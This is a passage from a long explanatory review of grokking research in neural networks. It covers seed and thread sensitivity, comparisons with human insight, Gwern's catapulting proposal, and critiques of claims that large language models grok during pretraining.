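Threads are parts of a calculation that a processor runs side by side, and their number affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. The order can change the result because computers round at every step. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Ootani ran 300 seeds with one thread and again with four, changing nothing else, and 49 seeds switched between success and failure. One seed's accuracy on withheld sums fell from 80% to zero, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. But the total number of successes hardly changed, with 74 using one thread and 81 using four. Similarly, in a comparison of two kinds of processor, 19 of 100 seeds had different outcomes, but the totals were 86 and 85 successes.

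If about 25% of runs succeed, two researchers who each do one run with a different seed will get opposite results about 37.5% of the time. If one of them has also changed a setting, they can easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of that setting.

Ootani counted a run as grokked if it ever reached 70% accuracy on withheld examples. The networks in these runs memorized only slightly before they generalized, so the study is better evidence about whether networks generalize than about long delays before they do.

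In a follow-up that September, *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026), Ootani trained networks of up to 50 million weights and tightened the criterion by requiring a run to score at least 70% on two tests in a row. Ootani also withheld whole rows of the addition table, which made some answers impossible to work out and set an exact ceiling on accuracy. None of the 144 runs significantly exceeded its ceiling at the end of training. Four would have appeared to exceed it if Ootani had used each run's best score instead, because the highest of about 150 test scores, each based on only 30 sums, is partly luck.

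The follow-up did not reproduce one of the July findings. In the July results, the share of runs that generalized rose from 20% without weight decay to 90% at a moderate setting, then fell to zero at a strong one. The share did not fall in the follow-up, which trained the networks from scratch, and Ootani no longer considers the pattern a general law. However, the follow-up tested weight decay only up to 0.3, while the earlier collapse was at 1.0.

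### The conditions for grokking

These experiments point to four conditions. The last is more of a strong help than a strict requirement.

| Condition | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Limited data | With 60% or more of the sums, Nanda's networks generalized immediately. |
| Repeated passes | When a network got new five-digit sums at every step, it did equally well on training and test sums throughout. When it saw only 700 sums again and again, it grokked. |
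| Enough capacity | Song and Ye's smallest networks could not learn the table, and somewhat larger ones generalized without a lag. |
| Regularization, such as weight decay | Nanda's networks memorized and never generalized. Prieto's grokked without it after the change to the probability formula. |

Regularization is any technique that discourages a network from overfitting. Nanda and colleagues also produced grokking with dropout, but not with a different penalty on the weights.

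Grokking can also fail to happen because there is too little data. When Nanda's network trained on only 10% or 20% of the sums, it did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. So grokking happens in a middle range, where there is enough data for the network to end up using the general method but too little for it to do so from the start.

### How the word has been stretched

Humayun and colleagues asked whether a network that generalizes at the usual time might still grok some other set of examples. This led them to count late resistance to subtly altered images, which they called delayed robustness, as grokking. In one case, a standard image network began to resist the altered images after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps, it classified them almost as well as ordinary test images.

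This delay is real but different in kind. Power and colleagues withheld a fixed part of the table before training began. Humayun and colleagues created new altered images after every training step, designed to fool the network in its current state. Their network also never went through a stage where it had memorized its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Applying Song and Ye's formula to its accuracy on ordinary test images would not show the long lag that Power and colleagues saw.

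The question Humayun and colleagues started from also makes their claim hard to refute, because if a network shows no delay on the usual test, we can always look for a harder test on which it improves later. The clearest exception to the "always" in their title comes from their own paper, which reports that networks with batch normalization did not grok.

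## Is grokking like a person suddenly understanding?

When Neel Nanda posted his work on grokking online, a reader asked how it related to the "aha" moments everybody has had, which the reader said people seem to reach faster when someone describes what is going on. Nanda answered that the shared name might be just "a vague analogy" and that he didn't claim to understand neuroscience. But he saw a possible similarity in how he learns something difficult. He is confused at first, then partly sees a structure, and then it clicks. He suggested that perhaps the mind reinforces a useful explanation, which makes it more useful, so the reinforcement speeds up.

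Nanda doubted that people come to a sudden understanding by looking at the same data repeatedly. He thought people fit a new problem into what they already know, whereas his networks started from scratch. Other readers disagreed. One described meeting an unknown foreign word for the fourth time, remembering the three earlier occasions and working out the meaning from what they had in common. Another remembered discovering as a small child, from a long list of numbers, how the digits change as we count.

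These are recollections rather than measurements, but they raise separate questions about repetition, prior knowledge, hints and the feeling of insight. Researchers have studied some of these questions by directly comparing people and networks.

### Repetition

The best-known grokking run repeated its training examples about 110,000 times. The reader learning the foreign word needed four encounters, presumably in four different sentences, and so learned from varied examples rather than one repeated example.

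*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) compared the effects of variety and repetition. Participants saw a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, with a copy of one picture in the middle, and had to choose the number that went with it. The right number was always three places clockwise from that picture in the ring. Participants could discover this rule or memorize a number for each picture. Small transformers learned a version of this task.

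For some learners, every picture was equally likely to appear, while for others a single picture made up about 92% of the trials. Both groups finished training with similar scores, so the researchers used two further tests. One used new pictures, which learners could solve only by using the rule, and the other used familiar pictures without the information needed for the rule.

| Learners and training | Score using the rule | Score from memory |
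|---|---|---|
| People, varied | 86% | 7% |
| People, repetitive | 17% | 97% |
| Networks, varied | Nearly 100% | About chance |
| Networks, repetitive | About 10% | Nearly 100% |

Guessing would score about 10%. Both people and networks were more likely to learn the rule from varied examples and to memorize repeated ones. This supports Nanda's doubt about staring at the same data, but it doesn't show what people would do after 100,000 repetitions, which is when grokking is surprising.

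The closest study of living learners is *Do Mice Grok?* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024), which reanalyzed recordings from four mice that had learned to tell one target odor from hundreds of others. The mice were almost perfect after eight days, but their training continued for another 18. Their behavior stayed the same over those 18 days, while neural activity in a smell-processing area distinguished the target from the other odors more and more clearly. Mice that trained longer also tended to do better on difficult new odors.

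In some networks that grok, the gap between two categories keeps widening after the network has learned to tell them apart. Guided by theories of grokking, Kumar and colleagues looked for this in the mouse recordings and found a similar widening, even on the trials that were hardest to classify. They also trained a small network on an artificial version of the task, and it suddenly began to classify the difficult odors long after it had learned the training ones.

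We can't tell whether the mice also improved suddenly, because they encountered the difficult odors only after training ended. They might have classified many of those odors correctly on day eight. The recordings also covered only about 15 to 20 neurons per mouse each day. The study is decent evidence that a brain can keep learning after behavior stops changing, but it can't show a generalization lag.

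### Prior knowledge and hints

Unlike Nanda's networks, no adult learner starts from scratch. But networks can have prior knowledge if researchers teach them one task before another.

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) compared about 300 people with neural networks, one matched to each person, in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*. Both had to remember where six plants grew on an imaginary planet in summer and winter. The winter location was always the same angle from the summer one, such as 120° clockwise. They then learned six new plants, for which the angle was either unchanged or differed by 30° or 180°.

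People and networks both started better on the new plants when the angle was the same or similar, but a similar angle also confused them more when they returned to the first six plants. After a 30° change, the networks applied the new angle to the old plants and lost the old rule, whereas after a 180° change they kept the two rules separate. People varied more. Some used one rule for everything, which helped them with new plants but confused them more later, while others learned the plants individually and did worse on new plants but were less confused later.

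Nanda contrasted people with networks that start from scratch. But a language model starts fine-tuning with much prior knowledge, which makes it more like an adult learner and less like the networks in the grokking experiments.

The effect of training order may be a more lasting difference between people and networks. In a further experiment by Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, people who saw varied pictures first learned the rule and still remembered it after a block of repetitive ones. The networks also learned the rule, but lost it as they memorized the repeated pictures. Even this difference may depend on the network, since *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) reports human-like effects of training order in networks that can learn from examples in their input as well as by changing their weights.

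The reader who wrote to Nanda was right that hints help people. *Where Does Eureka Come From?* reviews experiments in which true hints helped people solve problems faster and false hints made problems harder. Someone struggling with modular addition might get it at once if a friend said, "Think of a clock." Nanda's network couldn't use that sentence, because its only inputs were symbols for numbers. A chatbot can use the hint, but that isn't grokking, because no training takes place.

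### The feeling of insight

For people, an "aha" moment is partly a feeling. In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) showed 70 students videos of magic tricks and asked them to work out how each trick worked. After each solution, the students rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had felt an "aha". The ratings were higher when a solution felt pleasant, came suddenly and seemed certain.

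Correct solutions got an average "aha" rating of 66.5 and wrong ones 52.3, so the feeling does carry some information about whether a solution is right. But 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions were rated higher than the average correct one, so a student can feel a strong flash of insight about a wrong explanation, such as a hidden magnet that was never there.

Grokking in the narrow sense differs from a person's feeling of sudden understanding, which can accompany a wrong solution. Researchers identify grokking by correct answers on held-out examples, so nobody would say that a network had grokked if it suddenly adopted a wrong rule with great confidence.

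The feeling of insight may also affect what people learn. In the brain-imaging study *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, people tried to recognize objects in Mooney images, which are stark black-and-white pictures that look like meaningless blotches at first. When they recognized an object with a sense of insight, they were more likely to remember it five days later. They also relied on prior knowledge, such as what a camel looks like, to recognize the objects.

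### A sudden switch in people and networks

Researchers can compare sudden changes in behavior without knowing whether a network feels anything. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2024), Löwe, Touzo and colleagues gave 99 people and 99 networks a task with a hidden shortcut. People watched a cloud of moving dots, pressed one of two keys and found out whether they were right. At first, the correct key depended on the direction of movement, and the dots were orange or purple at random. In the hardest trials, only 5% of the dots moved together, and people got about 60% right. Then, without announcement, the color began to indicate the correct key every time.

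A person counted as having switched suddenly if their accuracy on the hardest trials rose more steeply than that of anyone in a control group for whom color never became useful. By this measure, 49 of the 99 people switched, on average 130 trials after the change. Afterwards, 39 of them said that they had used color. Among the networks, 46 of 99 switched, after an average of 175 trials.

The networks were about as simple as a network can be. Each had one input for motion and one for color, and multiplied each input by two adjustable numbers, a weight and a gate. Leaving out random noise, the network chose a key from the sign of

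output = (motion gate × motion weight × motion) + (color gate × color weight × color)

Training penalized large gates but not large weights. While color was useless, the penalty held the color gate near zero, but random noise in the updates could still make the color weight grow. That had no effect on the network's answers, because the weight was multiplied by a gate of almost zero. Once color became useful, the updates worked roughly like this:

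change in color gate ∝ (color weight × color × error) − penalty

change in color weight ∝ color gate × color × error

The weight and the gate each grow faster as the other gets larger, so the change is slow at first and then very quick. This resembles Nanda's guess about explanations that reinforce themselves, except that researchers can track the weight and the gate instead of relying on an impression.

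The equations also help explain why only some networks switched. With Löwe and colleagues' settings, and ignoring noise, the gate grows only if 0.22 × color weight × error exceeds 0.07. When color became useful, the color weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched, so an error of about 0.27 was enough for the gate to grow. It averaged 0.4 in the others, which needed an error of about 0.8. When the researchers started a new set of networks with weights typical of those that had switched, the share that switched rose to 71%.

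The networks switched suddenly only when their updates included noise, and all of them did when there was enough of it. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later. Networks with no penalty, or with one on the squares of the gates, generally discovered the color rule sooner, without the wide range of delays seen in people.

Regularization therefore plays a different role here than in Nanda's experiments, where weight decay helped a general method replace memorized answers. In this case, the penalty mainly kept the better strategy from developing.

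The close match between 49 people and 46 networks is also less impressive than it looks, because changing the noise alone could move the number of networks that switched anywhere from 0 to 99. The researchers had chosen the learning rate to match people's average speed, too. In somewhat larger networks, only 18 of 99 switched. The experiment shows that gradual updates to a few numbers can produce a sudden change without a special insight mechanism, but it doesn't show that people's brains work this way.

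The experiment didn't test grokking either. The color rule was introduced partway through training, so the networks couldn't have found it earlier, and they had no fixed set of examples to memorize first. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* (Peck, Lu and Rissman, 2026) likewise found that both people and networks can learn hidden patterns without explicit cues, and that the spread of a network's initial weights affects whether it learns them.

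Sleep might be a way to study regularization in people, because the connections between brain cells may weaken overall during sleep, a little like weights under weight decay. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to nap partway through the dot task. Of the 28 who reached N2, a deeper stage of sleep, 24 later discovered the color rule, compared with 14 of the 22 who reached only light sleep and 10 of the 18 who stayed awake.

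That is encouraging, but the researchers had predicted that light sleep would help most. In an earlier study with a number puzzle, 83% of people found the hidden rule after light sleep and only 14% after deeper sleep. The evidence about regularization is weaker still, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of the brain's electrical activity, and nobody knows exactly how that activity relates to the shrinking of connections.

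### Gwern's bet

Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, uses the comparison with people to recommend a different way of training language models. His argument has four main steps:

1. Language models know more than any person and can memorize whole pages after one pass, yet they make simple mistakes that people don't. People forget most of what they read but generalize well.
2. Training takes a model to the nearest solution that fits its data, which is usually a collection of memorized facts and shortcuts. The general solution may be very different and hard to reach from there.
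3. A brain has, very roughly, 100 trillion adjustable connections, about a thousand times as many as the language model GPT-3 had weights, and it learns from much less data. Gwern thinks that this spare capacity lets it move between very different solutions until it reaches a general one.
4. Developers should therefore try training enormous models on small amounts of data.

He suggests training a model with more than 10 trillion weights, possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of varied, carefully filtered text. With 100 trillion weights, that is a million weights for every word. By contrast, the largest K2-Horizon model had about 40 tokens of training text for every weight.

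Gwern proposes a method he calls catapulting, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. High rates would knock the model out of its current solution, and low rates would let it settle into a better one. He thinks it would be impossibly expensive to train a large language model until it fits all its data and then wait for it to grok, and that catapulting could reach the same kind of solution faster. The long wait in Goedecke's version is closer to the original grokking experiments than to catapulting.

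The step about brains is the weakest. A connection in a brain differs from a weight in a network, so their numbers are hard to compare. Gwern also mentions facts that don't fit easily with the importance of size, such as chimpanzees that seem to rival some people in ingenuity with brains less than a third the size. Children develop in spurts and watch the same video hundreds of times, which he sees as possible signs of catapulting. But he also lists the apparent lack of a human equivalent of grokking as one of the puzzles a theory should explain.

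Goedecke thinks the proposal is compelling even without any claim about how brains work. He thinks grokking in small networks and the size of the possible gain are enough to justify an expensive experiment, especially since AI companies do nearly the opposite. He uses the human comparison only as proof that better generalization is possible. That is fair, but the comparison doesn't identify which of the many differences between people and language models makes people generalize better.

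Without the brain comparison, the proposal depends more heavily on evidence from small networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that this evidence doesn't apply widely. According to the paper, researchers have produced grokking outside artificial algorithmic tasks only by making the initial weights unusually large, and studies that didn't use such weights found ordinary generalization.

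### Evidence from small datasets

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on a small amount of text, at most 100 million words, which is about as much as Gwern recommends. Goedecke notes that after four years, nobody seems to have produced a great leap in generalization. He also mentions an experiment in which a model with 9 billion weights trained on limited data showed no large jump. Many teams in the first BabyLM competition tried planning the order of the training data, but Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield report that none of these attempts was particularly successful.

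Goedecke expects Gwern to reply that these models were far too small and perhaps trained too briefly. That reply would have some basis, because Gwern's proposal calls for models at least a thousand times larger than the one with 9 billion weights. Gwern also cites recent work on learning from limited text that favors more weights, strong regularization and repeated passes, which fits part of his proposal. So the failures count against the idea that limited data alone is enough, but they don't test the whole proposal. Very few organizations could afford that test, and if it failed, the model could still have been too small or the training too short.

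Gwern therefore suggests cheaper tests. One is to train small language models on arithmetic and score them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, where memorized answers and shortcuts help least. A catapulted model might do worse at first but improve faster with more training and eventually overtake an ordinary one. Researchers could then look inside it for a general method of arithmetic, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition. Models have become far better at mathematics since Gwern wrote parts of the essay, when GPT-4 was current, so researchers would need to choose the problems again.

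Another test is to catapult a small image classifier and see whether it resists adversarial examples. Gwern thinks most other theories would not predict such resistance. But Humayun and colleagues had already found that small networks can gain it late in training, so the experiment would need a second network trained the same amount at an ordinary learning rate. If only the catapulted network became resistant, that would be good evidence for the method, whether or not brains do anything similar.

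Another of Gwern's ideas is closer to a person's moment of understanding. A model would train on the text of one hard problem, try to solve it, and repeat this perhaps thousands of times. He compares it to someone who thinks about a problem for weeks without progress and then suddenly sees the answer. He suspects that repeated thought slowly changes the brain, with help from sleep, until a new solution becomes available. The nap experiment is only loosely relevant, since the people in it were not trying to find a hidden rule.

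He calls this dynamic grokking and knows of no earlier work on it. He admits it would be hard to tell whether the method was working on a particular problem, because the model's answers might not change for many rounds. A fair test would compare the trained model with an unchanged copy that used the same amount of computing power to make more attempts. If only the trained model solved the problem, the repeated training would have achieved something that more attempts could not.

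## Do large language models grok during pretraining?

In his proposal, Gwern assumes that today's language models have not grokked. Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, report that one of them did, during ordinary pretraining. Both can be right, because they mean different things by "grokking".

### Why the original definition does not fit

Song and Ye defined generalization lag as the number of epochs between a model fitting the training entries and succeeding on the withheld ones. This measure works for a table of sums, but it fails in three ways when we apply it to pretraining.

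Pretraining lasts roughly one epoch, so we can't look for grokking by counting epochs. We could count training steps instead, but we would still need to withhold test questions of the same kind as the training questions. Power and colleagues did this by setting aside half of the division table. A language model trains by predicting the next token of web pages and is then tested on mathematics or programming, with no comparable split between training and test questions.

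The last problem is that a language model never finishes fitting its training data. A network can get every entry in a table right, but no model can predict every next word. "She went to the" might continue with "doctor", "window" or "wrong house". Song and Ye start timing only once training accuracy reaches 99%, which never happens with a language model.

Gning and Dohmatob point out that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and scoring well on new data are distinct events. Anyone who looks for grokking in pretraining has to replace the first event with something else. That is reasonable as long as the substitute preserves the surprising part of the original result, that the network improved on new entries when it had almost nothing left to learn from the ones it was trained on.

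### Copying and chains of facts

In an early study, *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens and tested whether it could copy text from its prompt. Each test contained 50 strings of random tokens followed by the beginning of one of them, which the model had to complete. The training loss leveled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion.

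The loss is an average over everything in the text, so it gives little evidence of when the model had learned what it could about copying from its training. Lv and colleagues accept this and offer another measure, a score for how much earlier text improves the model's predictions. This score stopped improving after about 1.85 billion tokens, long before copying accuracy did, which is better evidence of a delay. But ordinary text rarely requires copying a long string of nonsense exactly, so the model may have taken longer to learn a harder version of the skill.

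Later work predicts when copying begins without mentioning grokking. Models copy with the help of induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that these heads start to form after about this many training steps:

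steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of passages in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each passage. The size of the model made no significant difference. With the settings that Lv and colleagues used, 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 780 steps, or 400 million tokens. The surge in copying that they saw came after more than 30 times as much text. The two teams' models differed in other ways, including the learning rate, but the teams also measured different things. One measured the first signs of the mechanism, and the other measured exact copying of six-token endings. The length of the delay depends heavily on which sign of copying we choose.

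The formula also conflicts with one of the parallels Lv and colleagues drew with grokking. Their models learned to copy after about 38,000 steps whether the batches were large or small, and they compared this to networks that grok equally fast regardless of the amount of data. But according to Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23%.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, stayed much closer to the original experiment. They invented 2,000 people and things and 40,000 basic facts about them, then trained a transformer from scratch on all the facts and many of the conclusions that follow from combining two of them. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. After about 14,000 steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right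 but had never scored above 9.2% on withheld conclusions. After about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of the withheld conclusions right.

That is grokking in the narrow sense, in the same type of network as a language model. But the training was very different from pretraining, and the delay depended on the data. The training set in that run had 7.2 conclusions for every basic fact. With 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on the withheld conclusions before it had finished fitting the training set, so there was no long delay.

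Wang and colleagues also kept 5% of the basic facts out of all the training conclusions, and the network could not combine those facts with each other even after 2 million steps. It looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it needed a second copy of each fact in its upper layers. Nothing in training encouraged the network to store that copy for a fact that appeared only on its own.

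He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, repeated the task with networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, which avoids this problem. They also checked whether a network found the middle link, Michelle, before answering. One network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps and took about a million to answer the hardest new questions reliably. When the researchers added training questions that used each neglected fact in both positions, a network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps.

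They then added questions that used those facts only as the second step of a chain. The accuracy curve again looked like grokking, but the network did not use the middle link to get its answers, and it later failed to combine new facts with old ones. They call this "fake grokking". Even the networks that did find the middle link could immediately use a new fact only as the first step, not the second. These results apply only to networks with shared weights, but they are a good reason not to infer from a late rise in accuracy how a network reasons.

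### Ten checkpoints of a larger model

Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developers released checkpoints from its training. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

The team drew 10,000 samples from the model's training text in each of four fields: mathematics, programming, common sense and organic chemistry. They tracked the loss on each sample across ten checkpoints, spaced evenly between step 5,000 and step 1,100,000. They counted a sample as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a set limit and stayed close to its final value from then on.

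To measure generalization, the researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint, because raw checkpoints are bad at following instructions, and then tested it on benchmarks. They removed the 10% of test questions most likely to have appeared in its training data.

Li and colleagues found no grokking of the original kind, which would have required the model to memorize most of its text at about the same time and later improve on most of the test questions together. They write that this "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". The model memorized different texts at different times, and its benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after it had memorized a certain number of texts. This number was much higher for mathematics and programming than for the other two fields.

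They then looked for grokking on a smaller scale. They grouped the training texts by the checkpoint at which the model had memorized them, and the test questions by the checkpoint from which it answered them consistently. Software compared the meaning of the texts and questions and matched each group of texts with a group of questions. For mathematics, Li and colleagues show four pairs:

| Texts memorized at step | Matched questions answered consistently from step | Lag in steps |
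|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

In each pair, the loss on the texts settles first and accuracy on the questions jumps much later. Li and colleagues call this "local grokking". They think the later groups took longer because their material was harder.

### Where the lag could come from

A text can count as "memorized" here even if the model predicts it much less reliably than a person could recite a memorized poem. According to an appendix in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), another version of the paper, the team chose the loss limit for each field so that 20% to 25% of the texts would count as memorized before the last checkpoint. They also tried limits between 1.5 and 2.0 to check that the choice didn't matter much. A loss of 1.5 means that the model gave the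 correct next token a probability of about 22% on average, and a loss of 2.0 means about 14%.

Many of the texts cannot have been memorized in any ordinary sense when they qualified, because the model had not yet been trained on them. The first group in the table qualified at step 5,000 of 1,100,000. If the texts came in random order, the model had seen less than 0.5% of that group's texts by then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model reaches it. They explain that the model is then combining what it learned from other texts, and that earlier studies might have called this generalization.

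Power and colleagues would have counted success on entries the network had never seen as generalization, and rightly. So the lag in the table is mostly between two kinds of generalization. The model gets reasonably good at predicting mathematical writing, and later it gets good at answering mathematical questions. Most people would expect that order, since a student can usually follow the wording of a textbook before she can do the exercises.

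The sharp jumps are also less informative than they look, because the team grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. Suppose a model learns ten new questions at every checkpoint. If we group the ten it learned at step 615,000, accuracy for that group jumps from about zero to 100% at that step. Every group would show a jump like this, even though the model learned at a steady rate.

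Li and colleagues concentrated on texts that the model memorized early, which leaves few earlier checkpoints at which it could have learned to answer the matching questions. Grouping alone wouldn't make the questions come later than the texts. If we matched the four earliest groups of texts at random with ten groups of questions, one for each checkpoint, all four lags would still be positive about 26% of the time. Matching by meaning should pair them more sensibly, but Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with random matching, so we can't tell how much it adds.

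Fine-tuning is another possible source of later gains in benchmark scores. Li and colleagues tested each checkpoint after fine-tuning it with three passes through a set of instructions, which for mathematics meant worked problems. A later checkpoint might score better because it learns more from those problems, rather than because it could already solve them. The fine-tuning was light and the same for every checkpoint, which helps, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

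Goedecke has a simpler objection. In the paper's charts, the amount of memorized text grows smoothly while benchmark scores spike a little, drop and then climb steeply. He finds it plausible that a model needs a certain amount of raw material before it can generalize. If so, ordinary learning would also produce a lot of memorized text first and better scores later. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which followed memorization through pretraining, gives some support to an even simpler account, in which memorization and generalization develop in parallel.

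### Changes in the routing

The more original part of Li and colleagues' study is about what happens inside the model after the loss on a text settles. They recorded each text's pathway, the list of experts that contributed most to processing it in each layer, and compared these pathways in two ways.

The first measure is the distance between the pathways of two texts, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text's list of experts into the other's. In a simplified case, if one text goes to experts 3, 1 and 5 and another to 3, 7 and 5, the distance is 1. The second measure is how similar the router's choices for a single text are from one layer to the next.

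After the loss had settled, the pathways for texts in the same field grew more alike, and the choice of experts for each text became more consistent across layers. Pathways for mathematics did not move steadily closer to those for programming, so the model was not simply sending everything to the same few experts. Li and colleagues conclude that it was finding structure that related texts share. This resembles the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues measured before the jump in accuracy on modular addition. However, Nanda's team could identify exactly what method the network was building, which can't be determined from a list of experts.

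Across the four fields, benchmark accuracy correlated strongly with both distance (−0.93 to −0.98) and consistency (0.92 to 0.99), and much less with training loss. These figures come from at most ten checkpoints, because the team used only those after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Over such a period, almost anything that moves in one direction will correlate strongly with accuracy. The number of training steps probably would too, and it requires no computation, but the team did not include it in the comparison.

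They repeated the analysis on a model with 55 million weights, without fine-tuning, and again found strong correlations. That makes it less likely that fine-tuning produced the link between routing and accuracy, but fine-tuning may still have contributed to the lags in the table.

If the measures prove reliable, developers could use them to check on a model during pretraining without stopping to fine-tune and test it. This use doesn't depend on whether the process is called grokking.

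### Grammar the model has and hasn't met

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues object that Li's team fine-tuned its checkpoints and had no held-out set. They built a substitute for a held-out set from BLiMP, a test of English grammar. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model gets the item right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

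For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues picked out the shortest phrase that contains the contrast, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". They searched the text that their models trained on for these phrases. If either phrase appeared word for word, the pair went into the exposed group, and otherwise into the unexposed one. The lag is then

lag = step at which unexposed pairs reach 80% − step at which exposed pairs reach 80%

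They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-weight model with different random seeds.

A lag can appear by accident when we split a few hundred pairs into two groups. For each rule and each run, the team therefore made 1,000 random splits with the same group sizes and measured the lag in each. If c of them had a lag at least as long as the real one, the probability of getting such a lag by chance is about

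p = (c + 1) / 1,001

This is the comparison that Li's matched groups lacked, and it makes the study much easier to trust.

Most of BLiMP dropped out before this test. Of its 67 sets of sentence pairs, the models did well on 19 too early for a delay to be measurable, and never reached 80% on another 27. In some others, the contrast depended on the whole sentence, so there was no short phrase to search for. The team also required at least 100 exposed pairs and a score of 80% on the unexposed ones, which one set missed by 0.2 percentage points. Six sets were left:

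| Grammar rule | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set ("this sketch") | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set ("Paula references") | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set ("students perform") | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms ("the mushroom went bad") | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
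| Sentences with "there" ("There is soon to be...") | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

In one run, the second subject-and-verb set never reached 80% on unexposed pairs, so it has only two results. Muckatira and colleagues based their main analysis on the five sets that showed a lag, but they also report the sixth. None of the filters required the exposed pairs to improve first, so five out of six is a fair count for rules that these models learn at a convenient speed, but it is little evidence about the other 61 sets. The smaller and larger models generally showed the same order.

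So models tend to get a grammar rule right sooner in phrases that occur in their training text. But Muckatira and colleagues warn that a model that hasn't seen a phrase may still have seen the rule it follows. Training text that never includes "this sketch" still includes "this house" and "this morning" thousands of times, so the unexposed pairs don't test grammar that is new to the model.

The measure of exposure also ignores timing. The team searched the text from all 2,000 steps, so a pair counts as exposed even if its phrase first appeared at step 1,900, long after the model had learned to get it right. Exposure may also partly reflect how common the words are. Phrases that appear in a sample of web text probably contain more common words, which a model learns about first. A random split mixes common and rare words evenly, so it can't rule this out. Muckatira and colleagues mention a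 study in which word frequency made little difference to grammar scores, but it tested fully trained models, and these lags occur very early in training. Matching the two groups for word frequency would show whether it explains the lags.

The models also never fitted their training text. The loss was still about 4.0 at the last checkpoint, so they gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 2% on average. The title calls the finding an analogue of grokking, which is about right. The finding is about how soon models extend a rule from phrases in the training text to phrases that don't occur there, and developers might use that to decide when a model needs different data.

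### From sums to "understanding"

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Li and colleagues' evidence less carefully. It suggests that if delayed generalization appears across domains and develops similarly in each, it may be a regularity "or perhaps a law". But Li and colleagues found that the timing of generalization differed between groups of texts, and they studied only one large model.

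Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues go further in their 2026 textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*. They correctly explain that researchers first saw grokking on small tasks such as modular addition. They then write that grokking suggests longer training can lead to "qualitative shifts from memorization to understanding", and that this matters for language models because good human-written text is running out.

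The figure beside this passage shows Nanda's network learning to add modulo 113. The word "understanding" is defensible for that network if it means having a general method for the whole table, since Nanda and colleagues found the method in the weights. But nobody has found a comparable method that a language model acquired by rereading its text. The evidence on repeated text is also discouraging, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit of further passes faded after about four. Even in small networks, a late rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee the intended kind of reasoning, as He and colleagues found with their chains of facts.

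For ordinary pretraining, the evidence supports only a weak sense of grokking, in which a model learns different things at different times and may learn some of them well after its overall loss has flattened. "Late improvement" would describe this just as well, without implying that the model first memorized its text and then understood it. Nobody has yet seen a language model in ordinary pretraining grok in the narrow sense, by fitting its text almost perfectly, failing on new text of the same kind and then suddenly succeeding. It would be surprising if they had, because ordinary pretraining makes only one pass through trillions of tokens. The narrow sense could still apply to a language model that goes through a small dataset many times, as the network with the invented facts did. Gwern wants someone to try this kind of training.

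## Do sudden jumps in ability come from the model or from the measure?

The grokking experiments followed one network through training. When people say that a language model's ability jumped suddenly, they are often comparing separate models and mean that a large one can do something smaller ones could not.

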